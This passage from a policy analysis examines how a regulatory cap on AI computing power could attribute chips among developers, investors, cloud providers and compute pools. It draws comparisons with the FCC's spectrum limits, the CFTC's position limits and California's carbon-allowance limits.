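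Auditors also accept errors too small to matter to investors. A billion-dollar error may be tolerable for a company worth a trillion dollars, but at Colossus 1's cost, a billion dollars buys more than 21,000 H100e, over 4% of the cap. The company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. That may be adequate for deciding how to present a debt, but a regulator would want to read the contracts itself when deciding whether a developer must give up 300,000 H100e.

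## Investors' clusters and computing power paid for in shares

In a compute-for-equity deal, a developer pays for computing power at least partly in shares, so its supplier also becomes one of its owners. The example company has such a deal for the 50,000 H100e in its investor's cluster. A regulator would have to decide which company those chips count towards, and whether the shareholding means that all the two companies' other computing power should be counted together.

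### Clusters that investment firms run

During the 2023 chip shortage, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz began supplying chips to the startups it funds, through a program it named Oxygen. Midha and Harris (2024), in *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*, explain that cloud companies were then favoring large customers. A startup had to commit to three years to get an hourly price that had recently required a six-month contract. One startup with a signed contract had to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much. With about 550 companies in its portfolio, Andreessen Horowitz could bargain for many of them at once.

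The Information reported that the firm had secured thousands of chips and planned to expand to more than 20,000. If all of them were H100s, 20,000 chips would be 4% of a 500,000 H100e cap. Mascarenhas (2025) reported in *Dealmaker* that by September 2025 Oxygen had grown into several private clusters, partly rented and partly bought, which the firm offered to startups along with cash in exchange for equity.

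Three parties can have a claim to a rented chip in Oxygen: the cloud company that owns it, the investment firm that holds the contract, and the startup that runs programs on it. A count based on ownership would attribute the chip to the cloud company alone, while a count based on use would attribute it to the startup only if the investment firm had to name its users, like any other reseller.

An investor's cluster can also become an ordinary business. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross committed more than $100 million to the Andromeda cluster, which had over 4,000 chips by early 2024, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*. Startups they had backed, such as the voice company ElevenLabs, used it to train models. In 2025 Andromeda's two founders joined Meta, and Andromeda became a separate company. It leases chips from many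 providers, manages tens of thousands at a time and hopes to reach 100,000 in 2026.

Andromeda says it gives no preference to companies in its founders' portfolio. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Andromeda*, compare its current role to that of a procurement team shared by startups. In 2024 a regulator could reasonably have counted the cluster against the founders' investment firm, which chose both the startups and the chips. That would make less sense now, although the firm still has a stake in Andromeda. A rule based on the founders' personal ties might even add Andromeda's chips to Meta's total, though neither founder still has an active role in Andromeda.

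### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

Much larger sums are involved when a cloud company invests in a leading developer. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study published a year later, lists the amounts that the companies or the press had made public:

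| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". The cloud company receives equity largely in exchange for computing power. At least one of the companies had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

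One cloud company wrote that it risked little by building for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. This is a reason to count the chips against the owner's cap as well as the user's, since the owner had already planned for taking them back.

The staff found that the investors' rights differed a good deal:

- **Equity and revenue.** Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Cloud companies also received part of the revenue from their partners' models.
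- **Consultation.** At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.
- **Exclusivity.** OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

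The study hides many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which company had which right. It also takes no position on whether any investor controlled a developer.

The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI changed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company and gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. At that point, a cap with a 25% ownership threshold would have counted all of OpenAI's computing power against Microsoft, while a cap with a 50% threshold would have counted none of it. If OpenAI had then issued 10% more shares and sold them to others, Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 24.5%, below the 25% threshold.

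### Chip makers as shareholders

Chip makers have tied supply deals to shares, either by investing in the customer or by giving the customer a right to buy shares in the chip maker. Under a nonbinding letter of intent from September 2025, Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The next month, Nvidia's competitor AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in steps, as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets.

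At Colossus 1's ratio of computing power to electricity, the two arrangements would cover about 8 million and 4.8 million H100e. Counting computing power by use makes both easy to attribute, regardless of who holds shares in whom.

Counting by shareholdings causes more problems. With a 10% threshold, AMD's unsold chips could count against OpenAI once OpenAI held its full stake in AMD. They could count from the day of signing if the cap treated options as already exercised, as the US rule on beneficial owners does. A cap would therefore need to exempt chips that a manufacturer holds for sale, but not the clusters it runs for its own research.

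### Three levels of control in British merger law

Competition authorities have had to decide whether some of these investors and developers count as one business. British law recognizes three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can significantly affect a company's policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has outright legal control. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control or moves it to a higher one.

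Material influence does not require a minimum percentage of shares. The CMA considers votes, board seats, supply contracts, the investor's expertise and the company's financial dependence together. It accepts that an agreement to supply computing power can give influence by itself if the developer becomes dependent enough on the supplier.

**Microsoft and OpenAI.** The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later with Microsoft's support. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) starts from the view, which Microsoft accepted, that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had to decide whether that influence had become de facto control.

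Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with over $13 billion, and had for years been its only supplier of computing power. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, and that its role as supplier of computing power let it apply significant pressure.

But Microsoft could not appoint a director, and its veto rights were mostly ordinary protections for an investor. It learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring him back, but so did the threat by most of the staff to resign. OpenAI also had other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

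In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusivity so that OpenAI could get more computing power from others, mainly for research and training. OpenAI also announced the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to invest $100 billion initially. The CMA concluded in March that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it.

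**Google and Anthropic.** The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not find that Google had even material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares had no votes, and it had no seat on the board. It could consult Anthropic's managers on important business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters.

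**Amazon and Anthropic.** Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and also had consultation rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether this amounted to influence, because the deal was too small to qualify for review either way. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant product or service in Britain. The decision therefore can't be cited as a finding that Amazon lacked influence.

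The developers could still refuse their investors' demands, so the large investments did not give the investors control. A sole supplier can make it hard for a developer to disagree, but a developer that can find other suppliers and investors can still do so. Shares without votes add little to the supplier's power, however much they are worth.

If a cap attributed a company's chips to any other company with material influence over it, Microsoft would have had to count OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, assuming its influence had continued. If the cap required de facto control, Microsoft's influence would not have been enough, at least on the facts the CMA saw. Microsoft already owned many of those chips, so a regulator would have to avoid counting them twice.

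The merger test would also be awkward to use under a cap because a developer that adds suppliers becomes less dependent on each one while its own total grows. Stargate weakened the case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it was also meant to give OpenAI much more computing power. A cap based on investor control would attribute less computing power to investors as the developer grew, and would miss the rest unless it also counted chips toward the total of the company using them.

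The test is also slow. The CMA took almost 15 months, and the most important contract terms changed about six weeks before it decided. It was looking for a change in control, because the time limit for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had long passed. A regulator enforcing a cap would need to assess the relationship as it stands and apply a provisional rule while it investigates.

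### Counting the investor's cluster

The table assumes that the example company's investor has no chips outside the cluster. It shows, in thousands of H100e, what each company would have to count under five rules. All five first count chips by use, and the last two also attribute the company's holdings to its 15% shareholder.

| Rule for the investor's cluster | Example company | Investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
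| Count against the investor | 750 | 50 |
| Count against the user | 800 | 0 |
| Count against both | 800 | 50 |
| Both, plus 15% of the company's other chips for the investor | 800 | 162.5 |
| Both, plus all the company's other chips for the investor | 800 | 800 |

The company is over the cap either way, but the first rule would let it get under the cap by replacing its two cloud contracts with eight more investors' clusters of 50,000 each and paying for all of them in shares. It would still use 800,000 H100e, but only 350,000 would count against it. None of its nine investors would come near the cap.

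Counting the cluster against the user closes that gap, and counting it against the investor as well stops the investor from stockpiling chips. An investment firm with a very large pool would then need the same exemption or higher limit as a cloud company with many small customers.

A cap should also treat payment in shares and in cash the same, since 50,000 H100e do the same work in either case. But an investor that takes shares may never send a bill for chip-hours, which can make the computing power harder for a regulator to see. A reporting duty would therefore have to cover computing power supplied in kind, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did for some foreign developers.

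### Whether a 15% stake should bring in everything

Under the last row of the table, a 15% stake would put the investor 60% over the cap. Counting this way would also worsen the double counting that low ownership thresholds cause, since six investors with 15% each would together count 4.8 million H100e.

The best argument for such a rule is that a supplier with shares has more power than its stake alone would give it. The example company depends on its investor for chips as well as money, and the investor may have a right to be consulted on major decisions or told of them in advance. The FTC staff found both kinds of right. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work itself: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". An investor with the chips and the right to use the models is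 much closer to being a developer than a pension fund with the same number of shares is.

This argument supports counting the chips the investor supplies, which the third rule already does, but it is weak for the other 750,000. The investor cannot run programs in the leased data center or the two clouds, and its 15% stake would not normally let it decide what the company runs there. Counting in proportion to the stake, as in the fourth row, is less drastic but no more accurate, since the investor cannot use 112,500 of those chips either.

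Fixed percentages have a further problem when a company pays for computing power in shares, because the investor's stake grows as the company uses the chips. Suppose the cluster would rent for $2 billion a year and the company is worth $40 billion. Paying the rent in new shares would increase the company's share count by 5% a year. The investor's stake would rise from 15% to about 19% after one year, 23% after two and 26.6% after three. Under a 25% threshold, the investor would have to count all 800,000 H100e in the third year, though it had supplied the same 50,000 chips throughout.

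It would be more accurate to attribute all of a company's computing power to an investor when the investor gains control over how it is used. Signs of control would include a veto over training runs, a right to move the company's chips to other work, or a right to appoint the managers who make those decisions. The CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, even while Microsoft was its only supplier of computing power.

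### One investor in two rival developers

A broad rule can also merge competing companies. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of the example company and 15% of a rival that uses 400,000 H100e. If a cap treats all companies with a common 15% shareholder as one actor, the two developers together have 1.2 million H100e, not counting the cloud company's other chips. The rival uses only 80% of what the cap allows, but would be in breach because it shares an investor with the example company.

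To comply, the two developers would have to divide a single allowance of 500,000 H100e. They would need to tell each other how much computing power they planned to use and when, the kind of exchange that competition law exists partly to prevent. Alternatively, the cloud company could decide the split for them, in which case the cap would give it new power over both.

Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so a rule that linked companies through any shareholding would add Google DeepMind's 1.6 million. It would treat three of the leading developers as one actor with about 4.5 million H100e, although they compete for the same customers. The CMA noted that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were rival products, and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests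 when setting its commercial policy.

A cap could avoid the merger by attributing holdings in only one direction. A developer's chips might count against an investor that directs its computing, but the investor's chips and those of its other companies would not count against the developer. This would protect the rival in the example. California's SB 53 links sister companies in both directions. That makes sense for two subsidiaries of one parent, but it would work badly if "control" included a minority stake held by a supplier.

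However, a common investor can also gain access to a developer's model outputs and staff. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, who spent most of their time with the other company. If a cloud company had such arrangements with two developers at once and carried results from one to the other, the three might in effect be running one research program on all their chips. The regulator would have to show that such exchanges took place, and could use the shareholdings only to decide which companies to investigate.

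### Many small companies with one investor

An investor could also back many companies that each stay below the cap. If Andreessen Horowitz's roughly 550 companies each used 1,000 H100e, they would use 550,000 in total, more than the cap allows a single actor. That total alone would not make them one developer, because companies in such a portfolio have different products, managers and customers.

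Computing power is harder to attribute if companies share their chips. Anjney Midha, who ran Oxygen, left Andreessen Horowitz to found AMP. Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* reports that AMP would "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams". The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026) reports that AMP has raised more than $1.3 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and others, and that several startups have agreed to use and share its pool of computing power.

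AMP owns no chips or data centers. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* reports that it pools capacity from several clouds and allocates it to research teams on demand. Its venture arm invests in companies, which then get computing power at cost. AMP estimates that 30% to 40% of the computing power inside independent AI laboratories sits idle, so pooling could get considerably more work out of the same chips.

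AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) gives targets of 200 megawatts by the end of 2026 and 1.9 gigawatts within five years. At Colossus 1's ratio of computing power to electrical power, these targets equal about 160,000 and 1.5 million H100e. The founding members include the French developer Mistral, the image-model company Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs and Periodic Labs, which works on AI for science.

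If six members shared 1.5 million H100e equally, each would have 250,000, half of what the cap allows. But a pool exists so that members can take unequal shares. If one member could use the whole pool for a month while the others waited, it could run a project on three times the cap. A regulator should therefore look at the most each member is entitled to use at once, as well as its average use. The regulator could also count the whole pool against AMP unless AMP identified the members using it, as with any other reseller.

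Even a strict limit on each member's draw would not stop several members from acting as a single company. The clearest evidence of that would be a single training run spread across capacity that different companies had drawn. AMP's meters might show this, because the chips in such a run usually start and stop together. Companies could also share model weights, training data or unpublished results, which would let them divide up a research program without linking their chips. A regulator would be more likely to find evidence of such sharing in contracts and internal messages, which the FTC and the CMA obtained in their investigations.

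An investor that can move chips from one company to another without the first company's consent is in effect managing a single fleet. Shared staff are weaker evidence. Midha helped to start Periodic Labs and spends three days a week there, but this doesn't show that he directs the work of Mistral or ElevenLabs. A common investor or supplier is weaker evidence still, since unrelated startups also buy through companies like Andromeda.

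If companies coordinate, the regulator would still have to decide how much of their computing power to combine. Suppose three companies hold 200,000 H100e each, and each puts 100,000 into a joint project. The project uses 300,000, which is within the cap, but the companies' combined holdings of 600,000 are over it. If the companies are otherwise independent, the regulator could count the project's 300,000 against each company, plus the 100,000 that company keeps for itself, for a total of 400,000 each. If their common investor can move all 600,000 into the project at will, the whole amount should count as one holding.

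## Attribution under spectrum and futures-market limits

Regulators in other fields have limited holdings for decades and have had to decide which assets count toward whose limit. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) polices how much radio spectrum one mobile phone company holds in an area. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts one trader may hold, and California limits how many carbon allowances one company may hold. All three add up the holdings of related companies. The FCC also counts leased spectrum against both the lessor and the lessee, and a cap on computing power could treat rented chips the same way.

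### Who holds a mobile license

Only a limited range of radio frequencies suits mobile phone service. The FCC, which licenses the frequencies, worried that a company might buy frequencies it didn't need in order to keep them from competitors. In 1994 it capped each company's holdings at 45 megahertz (MHz) of the main mobile bands in any one area. It later raised the cap to 55 MHz, first in rural areas and then everywhere, and abolished it on January 1, 2003.

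Since then the FCC has reviewed large holdings case by case. It uses a "screen" to pick out deals that would leave one company with about a third or more of the suitable spectrum in a local market. A company that exceeds the screen can still get approval.

Under the FCC's *Rules governing mobile spectrum holdings*, a company's total includes the spectrum of:

- any company it controls, where control includes the power to block decisions;
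- any company in which it owns at least 10%, or a smaller stake that gives it control in practice;
- any company whose operations it manages, if it can decide or significantly influence the services, terms or prices.

For indirect stakes, the FCC multiplies the percentages along the chain of ownership. In its example, A owns 20% of B, and B owns 40% of license holder C. A's interest in C is 8%, which is too small to count. If B owns 51% of C, the FCC treats B's stake as 100%, so A's interest is 20% and C's spectrum counts toward A's total. A 49% stake in a holding company would bring in all of its subsidiaries under the FCC's rule, but it brings in none under the Treasury's sanctions rule.

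Under the FCC's old spectrum cap, preserved in *CMRS spectrum aggregation limit* (2012), most stakes counted if they were at least 20%, or 40% if held by investment funds, insurers or bank trust departments. By the time the FCC (2012) reviewed its policy, it was generally counting stakes of 10% or more. A lower threshold catches more investors who have no real influence, but this does less harm when it leads to a review than when it forces a sale. A hard cap on computing power would be closer to the old rule.

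Under the old cap, a minority investor could also ask the FCC for a waiver to disregard its stake. The investor had to show that an unrelated party held at least half the votes, that it had no part in running the business itself, and that competition would not suffer. The example company's 40% stake in a joint venture that only the other partner uses might have qualified.

The FCC's spectrum cap counted non-voting shares like any others. Google's lack of votes in Anthropic mattered to the British competition authority, but the FCC would have ignored it if the stake was large enough. Under current FCC rules, options and warrants do not count until the holder converts them, unless the FCC finds that they already give control.

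In 1994, the FCC began counting management agreements toward a company's spectrum limit. Otherwise, a company at its limit could have run a competitor's network under contract and set the competitor's prices. The FCC's *Implementation of Sections 3(n) and 332 of the Communications Act* (1994) did not ban such agreements, because they could also help small companies find expertise. It did not count resale, in which a company buys calling capacity from a license holder and sells it to its own customers.

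The same test could distinguish among the firms that run data centers. A contractor that only keeps the servers powered and connected would not count as holding the chips. AMP, which owns no chips but decides which research teams get capacity from its pool, probably would.

### Counting a lease twice

A license holder can lease its frequencies to another company. The FCC's *Spectrum Leasing* describes leases in which the license holder keeps both legal and practical control of the spectrum, and leases in which practical control passes to the lessee for the length of the lease. If either kind lasts more than a year and allows commercial use, the FCC counts the spectrum against both the license holder and the lessee. It treats subleases the same way.

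When the FCC opened up leasing in 2003, it kept the discretion to count leased spectrum in reviews of either party to a lease. By 2014 it was routinely counting long leases against both parties, and that year it wrote the practice into its regulations (FCC 2014). It gave little reason for this beyond finding too little evidence to justify a change.

The order's account of competition gives a better reason for counting leased spectrum toward both the lessee's and the lessor's limits. A company may want spectrum to use or to keep from rivals. The lessee can use the spectrum now, while the lessor decides who gets it when the lease ends. Counting it toward both limits stops either company from getting around the rule, as it would with rented chips.

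Double counting is simple to administer because each party reports its own total. When AT&T leased licenses in South Carolina, for example, the application included one calculation for AT&T and another for the lessor (FCC 2025).

One of the two main exceptions covers leases of up to a year, which the FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2004) treated as raising no competition concern. This is reasonable for a phone network, since few companies would build towers and sign up customers on frequencies they might lose within a year. In a cap on computing power, the same exception would leave the same gap as the accounting exemption for short leases.

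The other exception helped smaller phone companies. In an auction that began in 2016, the FCC reserved some licenses for bidders that met certain conditions, such as not being a nationwide provider. If a company sought to qualify as a non-nationwide provider, the FCC did not count spectrum it leased from others against it.

### T-Mobile's leases and the weakening of the limit

In 2020, just after merging with its competitor Sprint, T-Mobile leased 10 to 30 MHz of spectrum from two related companies in areas with about 32% of the US population. The FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2020) put T-Mobile's total with the leases at up to 362.5 MHz, about half of all suitable spectrum. The threshold for the FCC's spectrum screen was 240 MHz at the time of filing and 250 MHz soon afterward.

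Verizon asked the FCC to investigate further and either reject the leases or make T-Mobile sell some spectrum. The FCC refused because neither lessor was serving customers, so no competitor would disappear, and because it was releasing a great deal of new spectrum. It also stressed that the screen was "not a hard cap". AT&T (2020), another rival, complained that T-Mobile exceeded the screen in markets with 82% of the US population.

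Counting the leases showed T-Mobile's total but did not reduce it. Counting the leased spectrum toward the lessors as well had little effect on them, because the leases covered far less spectrum than the trigger amount. Double counting would affect the largest lessors of AI chips, such as Google and Microsoft, much more, because they would already be far above a cap of 500,000 H100e.

The FCC has continued to avoid fixed limits. For its next large auction, of the Upper C-band, the FCC (2025) proposed no cap on what one bidder could buy, because a cap might keep companies out unnecessarily. The final order adopted that approach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026). The order also adds 160 MHz to the spectrum counted in the screen after the auction, which would raise a one-third trigger by about 53 MHz.

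A trigger that grows with supply makes sense for protecting competition, where a company's share matters more than its absolute size. It would be very loose as a safety limit, because a third of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is about 6.7 million, more than even Google owned.

The clearest evidence that companies try to get around the FCC's attribution rules comes from its discounts for small bidders. In an auction that ended in 2015, two small companies claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts, although the satellite television company Dish held 85% of the equity in each. The FCC's control test worked: the agency found that Dish controlled both companies through its contracts with them, and denied the discounts. The companies gave up some of their licenses, but Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Sets June 2026 Auction Date for AWS-3 Spectrum, Expands Robocall Rules* (2025) reports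 that the FCC scheduled these for resale in June 2026, more than a decade after the first auction.

### Futures positions and independent affiliates

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. A trader with a very large position can distort the price, so the CFTC sets position limits. In the last weeks before delivery, for example, a speculator may hold no more than 1,200 corn contracts, or 6 million bushels.

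*Position Limits*, by CME Group, the company that runs the main US futures exchanges, explains that a trader must add up the positions in every account whose trading it controls and every account in which it has an ownership interest of 10% or more. The 10% test was already in the CFTC regulations of 2003. The CFTC also combines the positions of people who act together under an "express or implied agreement".

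In *CFTC v. Hunt* (1979), a federal appeals court applied this last provision and held that members of the Hunt family of Texas had broken the soybean limit by splitting a position among themselves. The limit was 3 million bushels per trader, and together they held more than 20 million. The court inferred an agreement from circumstantial evidence, including loans within the family. A regulator could use similar evidence against developers that divide a research program among several companies.

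The 10% test can also combine companies that make decisions separately. In 2016 the CFTC therefore let an owner leave out the positions of a company it partly or wholly owns if the two trade independently. The table lists the five conditions for this exemption, with a possible equivalent for two AI teams under one parent.

| Condition for traders | Equivalent for AI teams |
| --- | --- |
| Neither knows the other's trading decisions | Neither knows what the other is training or plans to train |
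| Each uses a separately developed trading system | Each has its own models, code and training methods |
| Written procedures and separate locations keep trading data apart | The teams have separate offices and clusters, and cannot see each other's results |
| They share no employees who control trading | They share no research leaders or staff who assign chips to projects |
| Risk-management systems do not reveal one side's trades or strategy to the other's traders | The parent can monitor costs and risks without passing on research |

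Suppose two teams each have 400,000 H100e. Together they exceed a cap of 500,000 by 60%, but with this relief they would be counted separately, and each would be 20% below the cap. Few existing companies could meet the conditions. For example, Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, both used Google's chips and some of the same software before Google merged them in 2023.

Even real separation would protect less in AI than in futures trading. A parent can give its traders money without choosing their trades, but when it moves 200,000 chips from one team to the other, it creates the concentration a cap is meant to prevent. To qualify for relief, the parent would have to fix the division of chips for a long period, perhaps a year.

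The parent also owns both teams' results. Unlike a closed futures position, which leaves only a profit or loss, a trained model remains useful, and the parent could combine the two teams' models and methods as soon as the training runs ended. The relief would therefore need a lasting ban on merging their work. That ban would make it harder to keep the models safe, since one team might discover a dangerous flaw that the other's models shared and be unable to warn them. An exception for safety warnings would help, but the teams might use it to pass on other research.

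The relief fits minority investments better. An investor that owns 15% of a developer and never learns what the developer is training has little influence over how it uses its chips. The 2016 rule also exempts owners from adding up positions if sharing the information needed to do so would break the law. A similar exemption would help rival developers that have an investor in common but are not legally allowed to share their plans.

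The CFTC gradually made this relief easier to claim. An earlier proposal would have required majority owners to apply for approval, but the final rule lets them claim relief by filing a notice in which a senior officer certifies that they meet the conditions. In a 2017 letter, CFTC staff agreed not to recommend action against companies that filed no notice, provided they supplied one on request. Under a cap on computing power, the same arrangement would leave the regulator unaware of a claim until it requested a notice.

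### California's carbon market

Companies in California's carbon market must surrender one allowance for each metric ton of greenhouse gas they emit. The state's Air Resources Board limits how many allowances each company may hold, so that nobody can corner the supply. The limit is 10% of the first 25 million allowances in the annual budget plus 2.5% of the rest. With a budget of 300 million, the limit would be about 9.4 million.

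The board requires companies to disclose corporate associations above 20% ownership, but only companies with ties above 50% share a single holding limit, which they can divide as they choose. The example company and its 60% subsidiary could split a limit of 500,000 H100e into 450,000 and 50,000, and would gain nothing by forming more subsidiaries.

California generally prohibits a company from holding emissions allowances in its own account on behalf of another. A similar ban on holding chips for others would outlaw the example company's financing vehicle and much of the cloud industry.

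The board has also accommodated the largest emitters, which could otherwise exceed the limit just by saving enough allowances to cover their emissions. It exempts a certain number of allowances that a company moves into a compliance account, because the company can't take them out again to sell. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt chips that a developer had permanently locked to a harmless use, but most AI chips can switch uses within minutes.

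### The example company as a spectrum holder

Under the FCC's method, all 900,000 H100e would count against the example company, provided its leases and cloud contracts run for more than a year. It owns 100,000 directly and controls the subsidiary that has 50,000. Its 40% stake in the joint venture is above the 10% threshold, so the venture's 100,000 count in full. The other 650,000 count because the company rents them.

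The four landlords would count the same 650,000. Because of its 15% stake, the investor would also have to count all the company's other chips except the joint venture's, where its indirect stake of 6% (15% of 40%) is too small to count. The table shows the totals in thousands of H100e, assuming that none of these actors has other chips. The last column includes the effect of relief like the CFTC's for the joint venture and the investor, assuming both meet the conditions.

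| Actor | Spectrum method | With relief for independent affiliates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example company | 900 | 800 |
| Financing vehicle | 200 | 200 |
| First cloud | 200 | 200 |
| Second cloud | 200 | 200 |
| Investor | 800 | 50 |
| Other partner in the joint venture | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of all counts | 2,400 | 1,550 |

The FCC's method attributes 2.4 million H100e to these six actors, although only 900,000 exist. The relief reduces the company's total to what it uses and the investor's total to what it supplies.

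The company's total depends heavily on the FCC's exceptions. If a regulator classed the two cloud contracts as resale, 400,000 H100e would no longer count and the company would be exactly at the cap. If the company instead rented all its outside capacity for a year or less at a time, only 250,000 H100e would count. A computing cap that adopted the FCC's double counting would have to omit both exceptions.

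### Official registers

Spectrum, futures positions and carbon allowances are much easier to count than chips. The FCC issues every license for a particular band in a particular area. Under the 2003 rules, a license holder that leased out spectrum while keeping control of it had to notify the FCC of the tenant, frequencies, area and length of the lease, usually at least 21 days before the tenant began to transmit. The FCC later let many leases start as soon as its system had processed the filing, but it still received the details before the lease began.

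Futures brokers report large positions to the CFTC every day, and each position exists only as an entry in the market's books. California's allowances likewise exist only in an official tracking system, which can block a transfer that would put the buyer over the limit.

A chip works whether or not anyone has registered it. Its owner can sell it, ship it abroad or rent it to a different customer every hour, and no central record of cloud use would show the change. A regulator would have to build a register and then look for chips that companies had left out of it.

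A cap on computing power would also be harder to enforce, because chip owners have no license that a regulator could cancel unless lawmakers create one. Under the old spectrum cap, some buyers had 90 days after receiving a license to sell their excess holdings, and the FCC could cancel the license and keep the money if they did not.

The FCC measures spectrum holdings market by market, because frequencies licensed in Ohio cannot be used to carry calls in Texas. But a developer in Texas can use chips in Ohio or Norway, so a cap on computing power would need a single total for all locations, including countries where the regulator cannot demand records.

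Hourly rentals would be the hardest to track. If the example company kept 450,000 H100e on long contracts and rented another 350,000 overnight, it would exceed the cap by 60% every night. Notices like the FCC's would cover only the long contracts, so the regulator would also need the cloud providers' billing records.
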